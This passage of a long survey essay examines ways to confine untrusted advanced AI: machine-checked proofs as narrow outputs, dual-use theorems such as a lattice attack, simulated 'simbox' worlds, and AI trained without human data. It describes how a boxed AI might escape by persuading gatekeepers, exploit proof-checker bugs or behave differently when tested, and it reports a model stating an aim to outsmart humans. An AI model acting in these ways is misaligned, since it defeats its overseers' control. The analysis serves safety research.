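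However, restricting the number of bits limits only how much the oracle can communicate, and does little to limit what is at stake. A one-bit answer to "Should we launch the missiles?" could kill millions of people. People protect against that kind of harm by choosing which questions to ask and which options to offer. They also have to invent the options, because if none of the 1,024 chemicals works, a ten-bit answer can't provide one that does. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with inventions that nobody could have put on a list, and a low-bandwidth oracle can't deliver those.

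### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Some long answers are safe to accept even from an untrusted source, because checking them is much easier than finding them. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct.

Mathematical proofs can work the same way on a much larger scale. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. This was not a containment experiment, and Alpöge guided much of the work, but it shows how people can come to rely on an AI's answer without reading it.

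The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled it. The communities confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

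Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the results, which also cover a more general form of the hypothesis, relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the same from MIT. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's AI helped check a proof it had helped write. This would be a serious problem if everyone had to take Claude's word for the result, but anyone can download the proof and run the checkers.

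On November 25, Luke Sernau posted a much shorter version he had written with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant to be readable. Rubinstein's group ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all accepted it.

Both versions are far too long to count as a narrow output, but a checker can take in millions of lines and output a single bit, "accepted" or "rejected". Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can keep that bit and delete the rest. The bit is also more trustworthy than a "yes" from a low-bandwidth oracle because it comes from the checker rather than from the AI. To deceive people, an AI would have to defeat the checker or get them to misunderstand what was checked.

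There is a real danger that people will misunderstand what a machine-checked proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot this quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups has around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted.

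Readers can also assume that the code covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

Proof checkers can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's proof checker. Some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. He nevertheless supervised Claude in building con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem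 if the set theory behind the proof is consistent. A compiler bug could still undermine the checker, so he also used AI to make a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share that bug.

Finally, Lean code is a program, so running it gives an untrusted AI access to a computer. The Xena post describes putting 13 million lines of Claude's code in a sandbox before trying to compile them, because such code could in theory delete all the author's files. For the Riemann proof, the independent checkers read an export that could not run malicious code. A laboratory that wanted to use proofs as the only output from a boxed AI would need the same precautions.

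Mathematicians will also want to know *why* the hypothesis is true, which takes more than one bit to explain. Rubinstein has been writing a human-readable guide with the help of three companies' AIs. The version of November 22 is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen steps unproved in the guide itself. Such explanations are free text, so a boxed AI that wrote them would again have a wide channel to its readers. A mathematician who picked up a false idea from one could still test it in Lean, but Alice cannot test most of her instructions.

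### True theorems with harmful uses

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is safe to publish. On November 30, ten days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results. Three papers support the security of lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack. The papers came with Lean proofs, but *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Number 10, 2026) notes that formal correctness doesn't guarantee that the proofs match every published claim.

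A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. Many encryption systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency. According to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure. The new attack exploits it, but gains an advantage only when the structured parts of the lattice are extremely large. In current standards, these parts have size 256, 512 or 1,024.

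The attack is useless against those standards today. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says it remains confident in its standards. But CIRG expects improvements to the attack in the near future, and nobody knows whether they will make it practical.

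If a boxed AI could output only machine-checked theorems, this attack would still pass through the filter, and so would a practical one. A practical attack would be more dangerous because it was correct. The AI wouldn't need to deceive anyone or have aims of its own, since a person who read the theorem could do the damage.

The lattice results don't rule out that people can recognize a dangerous answer. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16, two weeks before publication. CIRG had a public assessment ready by the time the papers came out. Its members had used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would require, so this check wasn't purely human.

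Anthropic used a form of output isolation here, in which a few chosen readers saw the answer before everyone else. The delay helps because defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it. It helps less when replacing the vulnerable systems takes years. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies announced on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

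### Learning from a model without taking its advice

People could also learn something useful from an untrusted model by studying what it has learned instead of asking it questions. Chris Olah, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested using models as a kind of microscope. People would train a model on data, examine the patterns it had found, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions, so Alice would have no instructions to follow.

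In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues published a test of this idea with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for concepts that influenced its moves, and kept those that were unusual in human games and that another neural network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions than they had before the training.

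Four players are too few to measure the benefit, but the result suggests that strong human experts can learn something from a model's internals that human games had not taught them. Chess is a favorable case because players can test an idea by playing it out and AlphaZero has no reason to mislead them. A more capable model might contain concepts that no person can grasp, and copying a design out of its weights without understanding it would put people back in Alice's position. It might also matter whether the model could anticipate the inspection, since Babcock and colleagues' warning about the log files of a very intelligent system would apply to its internals as well.

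### Which work people can check

How well the dilemma holds up therefore depends on the kind of work.

| Work | How people can check it | Time needed | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | A program checks every step | Hours or days | A misstated theorem, or a harmful use of a true one |
| Forecasts | They wait and compare | As long as the forecast covers | Rare deliberate errors, or the effect of the forecast itself |
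| Drug candidates | Laboratory tests, then trials in patients | Years | Rare or delayed harm |
| Software | Tests, and proofs of particular properties | Minutes to months | Behavior that nobody tested or specified |
| Strategy | Debate, then seeing what happens | Often never settled | What would have happened otherwise |

Forecasts can be very short and are easy to score, but neither a good track record nor random checks of an oracle's answers give much protection against a rare deliberate lie.

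Drug candidates suit a narrow output better than Yudkowsky and Soares's mention of curing cancer might suggest. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰, so naming one takes only about 200 bits. Doctors can also test whether a drug works without understanding why. They used general anesthetics for more than a century without a good explanation of how the drugs cause unconsciousness. So Alice's ignorance isn't always a problem, as long as she can run a trial. But even if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, it could still affect about one patient in a thousand.

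Software, unlike a simple molecule, can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers at an ordinary company wrote that code, and regulators took years to uncover it. Tests alone are therefore weak evidence about a program from an AI that might be hostile. A formal proof is much stronger evidence, and con-leche shows that an AI can write a useful program along with a proof of its most important property. That property, that the checker must never accept a false theorem, was unusually easy to state. Nobody has a comparable definition of everything a web browser should and shouldn't do.

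Strategic advice is the hardest kind of output to check. If an AI advises a government to raise interest rates and a recession follows, economists can argue for decades about whether the advice was bad, because nobody can rerun the economy without it. Narrowing the channel doesn't help, because the advice may be only one bit long. People can ask the AI for reasons and debate them, but a long, persuasive argument requires the wide output channel that isolation was supposed to prevent.

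Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma is therefore strongest for strategy and complex inventions, and much weaker for proofs and simple molecules. They would probably answer that developers want a superintelligence mainly for the work that is hardest to check, and will connect it to everything else anyway under commercial pressure. A laboratory could still get valuable work from an untrusted system if it used the system only for theorems and drug candidates and controlled who saw the results.

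## Could a capable AI be built without human knowledge?

A game program trained only by playing against itself contains no information about people, so it has no basis for persuading a human gatekeeper to release it. If developers could build an AI scientist the same way, it would be much safer to confine than a model trained on internet text. The method has worked extremely well for board games, but nobody has yet extended it to general intelligence. Several researchers have proposed doing so, or something close to it, as a safety measure.

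### Learning Go from the rules

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. It had started by imitating the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play in 2017 and was trained on no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it learned.

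The program has one neural network, which takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it explores 1,600 simulated continuations, using the network to decide which are worth exploring. This search produces new move probabilities (π), which are usually much better than the network's first guess.
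2. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − π · log p, along with a small penalty on large weights. The first part corrects bad predictions of the winner, and the second pulls the network's first guesses toward the results of the search.
4. The improved network then guides a better search in the next games.

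The first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same basic algorithm but had learned from human games first, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

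To measure what human examples contributed, the researchers also trained an identical network to predict expert moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was slow to understand "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

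In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to three games.

| Game | Overtook an earlier champion program after | Opponent in the final match | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
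| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | AlphaGo Zero after three days of training | 60–0–40 |

AlphaZero fit an enormous amount of practice into these short times because 5,000 specialized chips were generating games at once. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

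AlphaZero's generality was also limited. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Only the learning method carried over from one game to another.

### What the games supplied

AlphaGo Zero's researchers listed the human knowledge they gave it. They supplied the exact rules, including the legal moves in every position. They used a formal scoring system because the ones people use are not well defined if a game stops early. They also matched the network to the grid of the board and used the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. This was a good deal of knowledge, but none of it would help the program understand a person.

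The rules provided most of what a teacher would otherwise have to. Because they are exact, the program could calculate the result of any move, so its simulated games were as good as real ones. Every game also ended with a clear score, even when both sides played at random, so the program could learn from its first game. And because it played against a copy of itself, its opponent was always at about the right level.

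Outside games, people rarely have all of this. No simulator can predict what a new drug will do to a patient as reliably as the rules of Go predict the next position, and no formula can score a peace treaty. Even within games, DeepMind went back to human examples for StarCraft II, a war game with hidden information and a huge number of possible actions. Its program AlphaStar, published in 2019, began by imitating human players.

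Research on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, revealed a different limit. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent from scratch to play the game without negotiating in words. It reached superhuman play in a two-player version, but in the full game its style was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. A good enough strategy works against anyone in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but when players need allies, the best move depends on what the others expect. An agent that has only played with copies of itself has learned the wrong expectations. An AI scientist raised in isolation might have similar trouble working with people, even if its science were excellent.

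### Growing an AI in a simulated world

Chalmers, whose work on leakproof boxes prompted Yampolskiy's proposal, suggested in 2010 that people create smarter-than-human AI inside a simulated world whose laws prevent anything done there from affecting ours. They could then watch how it behaved in many environments and decide whether to trust it before giving it access to the real world.

Chalmers went on to argue that a perfect version would be impossible, or at least pointless. People get nothing from a simulation they never look at, and once they look, information has leaked out and may affect what they do. The observers can also release the AI. If it could talk to them, it might list the diseases it would cure if they let it out. Even if it couldn't talk, an AI that had read human books could work out how its observers think and behave in ways that would persuade them to release it.

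Chalmers concluded that designers must also stop information from leaking *in*. They should not talk to the AI or give it anything written by people, and they should avoid quirks that suggest its simulated world was designed. They could never remove every clue, because they would still have made that world. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would, but that an imperfect simulation was still worth using for earlier, weaker systems.

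One of his variants runs the AI's mind outside the simulated physics, as video games do with their characters. An AI that studied its own body would find no brain, and might reasonably conclude that minds are not physical. This would also make it harder for the AI to find and rewrite its own code.

An AI kept this ignorant could do hardly any work for people. For example, it couldn't cure a disease it had never heard of. Chalmers proposed relaxing the isolation in stages once the AI seemed benign, first allowing limited communication and later contact with the real world. People would use the simulation to judge the AI's character before giving it useful work.

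Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) turns this idea into a testing program. His "simbox" is a simulated world without modern technology, where AI agents are born, grow up, cooperate and fight. They have no words for "computer" or "simulation". Magic replaces technology, so an agent that masters a difficult magical system shows the kind of ability that could produce inventions in our world.

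The story ends with a moral test. One agent gains power over all the others. It can then either bring them back to life and empower them permanently, at the cost of its own life, or keep permanent power at their expense. Human judges score the agents' behavior and can inspect their thoughts. The agents never see the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges.

Cannell is less worried than Chalmers about escape. He argues that knowledge limits what an intelligent agent can do, and that a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE would at best become another Plato, and more likely a farmer. He accepts that this argument would not apply to an agent that had absorbed much of the internet. Such an agent might be hard to contain, and it would spoil the test if it realized it was in a simulation.

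Cannell's main worry is religion. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so its good behavior would reveal little about its character. He therefore wants to design worlds whose inhabitants don't believe in divine judgment of how they treat others, and he notes that people have repeatedly come to believe in it.

The simbox can be useful even if little more than a score comes out, because its purpose is to test a *design* for an AI. Developers could then train a new agent of the same design on human knowledge and put it to work. Cannell estimates that, if all goes well, the testing might require only about one extra training run.

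But the agent that does the work would have been trained in a completely different environment from the agent that passed the test. Cannell himself writes that an AI's training environment shapes it more than its architecture does. If that is true of character as well as ability, an agent that was generous in a world of magic might not be generous after reading the internet. His proposal would be more convincing with evidence that character depends mainly on the design.

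A richer world is also harder to keep sealed. A simple world may not teach an agent enough to make the test meaningful, while a detailed one requires more computing power and contains more clues about its makers. Cannell suggests that the simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model. That would need little computing power, but the agents would absorb human ideas because every scene would come from a model trained on human writing.

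The closest experiments so far have been far more modest. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on about 3.4 million tasks in XLand, a set of automatically generated 3D worlds. The agents could then manage some games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. They generalized without any human examples, but only within a world of simple objects and short games, and they were still very far from being able to discover chemistry.

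### Knowing about the world but not about people

A less extreme approach lets an AI learn human science but keeps it from learning about humans. Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers were neglecting systems of this kind. They use "human model" to mean anything in the AI that represents what people want, approve of or do.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that an AI has designed a transit system for a new city. The plans look good, and the AI has supplied supporting arguments and figures. If the AI knows nothing about people, the fact that the plans look good is decent evidence that they *are* good. An AI that can predict human approval may have found a plan that merely looks good, which could be easier than finding a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. A higher score makes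 it less certain that the student knows the subject.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove this problem entirely. If developers keep rejecting designs that look bad and adjusting the AI until one looks good, they are still selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker, because it acts only when people review the results, not at every step of the AI's search.

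They also think that programming mistakes would be less dangerous in an AI built without human knowledge. Suppose a bug reverses an AI's goal, so that it tries to minimize what it should maximize. An AI meant to solve puzzles would become very bad at them, but one with a detailed model of human preferences might pursue exactly what people least want.

Evan Hubinger describes one such system, "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use tools that reveal its internal reasoning to check that this reasoning stayed on those subjects. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses as possible uses, and suggests that the economic benefits could exceed those of any other advanced AI.

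AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a narrow system of this kind can be very useful. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined experimentally and from a large collection of protein sequences. It therefore depends heavily on human knowledge, but it has no concept of people. If the concern is manipulation, an AI needs to be kept from learning about people, but it can still learn from what they have discovered.

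It is less clear that a science-only system could keep up in harder fields. Hubinger left this open in 2020 because it depends on how well machine learning handles scientific problems compared with language. Since then, general language models have reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A science-only system might have done as well, but no one has put comparable resources into building one. Developers who want the best mathematics have not needed to exclude other material, and they have had little commercial reason to try.

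Hubinger also sees a gap in the safety argument. An AI that thinks only about science could still design another AI that might think about people. Developers would have to prevent this separately.

### Telling the system what people want

An AI that knows nothing about people is hard to instruct. Someone who asks a human engineer for a good bus network doesn't have to explain that passengers dislike waiting in the rain, or that a village with few passengers still needs a bus. An AI told only to minimize the average journey time might cut off that village, because nobody wrote down that serving it mattered. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that written objectives usually leave out things people care about. Developers increasingly have the AI work out what they mean, which requires a model of people.

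The task itself can also reveal a lot about people. To design a bus network, the AI needs to know where passengers live, when they travel and how much room they take up. Even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about whoever thought it worth solving. For this reason, Kumar and Garrabrant think complete ignorance is difficult to achieve. They also raise a larger problem. If a system without human models solved theorem proving, or could manufacture things atom by atom, people would still have to decide how to use that power to make the world better, and the AI couldn't advise them.

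STEM AI also couldn't help make other AIs safe. It is supposed to be safe because it doesn't think about people, including what they would want from an AI. Hubinger considers this a serious drawback, since many researchers hope to use the first advanced AIs to align later ones (make them pursue what people intend). STEM AI might speed up technology and make powerful AI easier to build without making it easier to control.

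*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), the transcript of a debate between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raises another drawback. Developers can train an AI by scoring only its results, or they can also have people judge how it reached them. Judging the reasoning might catch a dangerous way of thinking before it does harm, but an AI trained to satisfy its judges will learn about them. Developers who insist on an AI that knows nothing about people would therefore have to give up this kind of oversight.

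Shah thought oversight was more promising and wanted more work on it. Garrabrant replied that the risks of manipulation and poor oversight both deserve attention, but that far fewer people were working on manipulation. He argued that it should be much easier to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or people than whether an AI that thinks about people is helping or manipulating them. Both agreed that some tasks require much less knowledge of people than others. Shah favored steering AI toward physics and engineering before sales and marketing, which developers could do without solving any of the technical problems.

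### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the most prominent recent case for relying less on human data, though its case has little to do with safety. It argues that the next generation of AI will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience". David Silver led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects their essay to one Sutton wrote in 2019, which claimed that the biggest advances in AI have come from methods that use a lot of computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

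The essay's word "predominantly" leaves room for some human data at the start, and its main example used some. Crouse (2025) writes in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* that the essay builds on AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof first learned from around 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify the correct ones. DeepMind also used a language model to translate human-written problems into the formal language for AlphaProof to practice on.

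Experience also requires contact with whatever the AI is supposed to learn about. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from the measured results. For example, a fitness assistant could earn rewards based on its user's heart rate, sleep and steps. Such rewards would partly tell an AI what people want without anyone writing it all down, but this approach is close to the opposite of boxing, because the agent would need less human text and far more access to people and their devices. It would also learn about its user from the user's reactions, which is the kind of knowledge Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to leave out.

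Investors have begun to fund such work. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, the largest ever for a European startup, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). The American company Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025 to build laboratories where AI systems can run physical experiments. A laboratory can give an AI something like the clear score of a board game, because a new material either conducts electricity or doesn't. But each attempt takes hours or days, and somebody has to let the AI operate the equipment.

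### Self-play with "zero data"

Some recent methods that apply self-play to language models are advertised as using no data. Andrew Zhao and colleagues published the best-known one, Absolute Zero, in 2025. A model invents short programming problems and then tries to solve them. It might have to predict a program's output, work out which input produced a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check each answer. The model also earns a reward for inventing problems that it can solve only some of the time, so the problems get harder as it improves.

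The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input. Their method still did better overall on mathematics and programming tests than comparable methods that had used tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

But "zero data" describes only this last stage of training. Absolute Zero started from existing models such as Qwen2.5, which had learned from up to 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them written by people. Larger starting models also improved more, with average scores rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. R-Zero, another 2025 method with "zero data" in its title, also starts from a pretrained model.

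AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because random moves in Go still produce a finished game and a winner. A language model with random weights produces gibberish. It would almost never write a program that runs, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Pretraining gets the model to the point where some of its attempts succeed.

R-Zero also shows how much self-training depends on a reliable score. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers each one several times, with the most common answer counted as correct. As the questions became harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from about 79% to 63% over three rounds. Self-play in Go doesn't have this problem, because the rules always determine who won.

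Such methods don't help a developer who wants an AI that knows nothing about people, because the model keeps everything it learned in pretraining. When Zhao and colleagues applied Absolute Zero to a model from Meta's Llama family, it wrote during one programming exercise that its aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans, although nothing in the self-play had mentioned humans.

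## Is recorded human knowledge the starting point of any capable AI?

Every general-purpose AI in wide use today started by learning from what people had written. Such a system doesn't have to rediscover chemistry or how to persuade people, because it starts with roughly what humanity already knows. If every capable AI has to start this way, developers can still restrict what it can access and what it sends out, but they can't build one that lacks human knowledge.

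### From a library to a training set

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how quickly an AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One reason he gave to expect a fast transition was a "content overhang". People had already written down much of what they knew, but no machine could understand it. A machine that learned to read as well as a person, but much faster, could absorb that knowledge quickly. It would get this boost only once, because it would then have little left to learn from existing writing.

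During pretraining, a language model learns to read and acquires knowledge at the same time, unlike Bostrom's machine, which learns to read before it reads the library. The model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason from the same long series of predictions. By the time it can understand a question, it has already learned much of the recorded knowledge that makes up the overhang.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens. Featherless' page on Qwen3-4B-Base, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 36 trillion training tokens in 119 languages, 120 times as many. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 200,000 years to read that much. The leading American developers no longer publish such figures for their best models.

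The supply of human text is limited. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, after adjusting for quality and repetition, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate. Qwen3's training set is already about 12% as large as the central estimate.

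Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of Qwen3's training data, including textbooks, questions and code. Microsoft had already used a larger share of synthetic text in Phi-4, a small model released in December 2024, where it made up about 40% of the training mix. If this share keeps growing, a future model might be trained on very little text written by people.

A model trained on synthetic text would still inherit human knowledge, because the AIs that write the text learned from people. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes modern models as close relatives that all learned from the web, directly or through other models' outputs. The exceptions are cases where something outside the model checks the results, as with AlphaProof's machine-checked proofs, though even AlphaProof started from proofs that people had written.

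### What stays in the weights

An air gap doesn't remove the knowledge in a model's weights. That knowledge is also a serious problem for historians, who would like to question a model that has no information about how events turned out. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that no prompt fully removes a modern model's hindsight. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompting is especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. For example, a model told to answer as an investor in early 1929 might recommend unusual caution without mentioning the coming crash.

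LLMpedia, an encyclopedia whose articles come entirely from model weights, gives an idea of how much a model can recall without looking anything up. Its article *Ranke*, which GPT-5-mini wrote about the German historian Leopold von Ranke, gives the correct years of his birth and death and names several of his books. But GPT-5-mini also wrote that he trained scholars at the University of Leipzig, where he was in fact a student.

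Anyone designing a box for a model trained on the web has to assume that the model knows a great deal about people and machines. Besides the psychology and computer-security texts that Babcock and colleagues wanted to withhold, the model has probably read Vinge's story of the prisoner, the rules of Yudkowsky's role-playing game, and many of the papers on how to contain an AI.

But a model's weights preserve only part of its training text. Qwen3-4B-Base's 4 billion weights take up about 8 gigabytes. At about four bytes a token, its training text would take up roughly 140 terabytes, or 18,000 times as much. Training keeps the patterns that help with many predictions, so a model usually retains a fact that appears in thousands of documents but often loses one that appears in two or three.

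*HiST-LLM*, a test of expert history, shows the effect in older models. Its Stanford AIMS Lab page describes 36,577 multiple-choice questions about whether a society had a particular feature in a given period. Two of the stronger models from 2024 got about 53% right, where guessing would get 25%. Newer models know far more. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2 on knowledge questions and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 94.4. Some of these questions may well be easier than HiST-LLM's, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

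Training data leaves out any events after its cutoff date. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLMLagBench* that a model may also mix outdated facts into its reasoning without any sign that they are out of date. An air-gapped model asked for the safest dose of a drug might confidently give a figure that has since been revised.

Private information is usually missing too, unless somebody has leaked it or the developer has trained the model on it. So a boxed model may know a lot about security guards in general but not its own gatekeeper's name or how the alarm is wired. It would have to get such details from the conversation, which is a good reason to keep conversations short and reset the model between them.

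### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Several groups have tested how much a language model depends on its training text by training one only on text from before a chosen date. Levine and colleagues released talkie, the largest such model they knew of, in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights each. A summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, puts the training text at 80 billion tokens and lists cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The different cutoffs let historians compare the outlook in texts from before and after a crash or a war.

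Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) introduced TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained it on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's libraries, and compared it with four other date-limited models and two trained on modern text. The models answered easy and hard sets of school science questions and took HellaSwag, a common-sense test that involves picking the most plausible continuation of a short description. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

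| Model | Weights (billions) | Text up to | Easy science | Hard science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 | 1875 | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 | 1899 | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 13 | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
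| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The old-text models do badly for their size. Talkie has eight times as many weights as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and only slightly beats it. Missing knowledge explains only part of this, because all text from before 1931 has to come from scanned pages, and the scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the efficiency to about 70%.

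The wording of the tests also affects the scores. Luo and colleagues took common-sense questions from HellaSwag about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and had an AI rewrite them in the style of the 1800s. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, almost level with talkie's, which stayed about the same at 52.3%.

The cleanest comparison is between talkie and a "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues trained on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as the twin on core language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on knowledge. When the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense to someone in 1930, the overall gap shrank by about half. A model can apparently learn to use language and numbers from almost any large body of human writing, but the facts it learns depend on the particular texts it is trained on.

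Researchers have also measured how well such models anticipate the future. They give a model a short description of an event and calculate

surprise = −log₂(p) / n,

where p is the probability the model assigns to the description and n is its length in bytes. If surprise rises by 0.1 for a description of 100 bytes, the model considers it about a thousand times less likely. Levine and colleagues did this with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the cutoffs of the models they measured, but not in a modern model from Meta.

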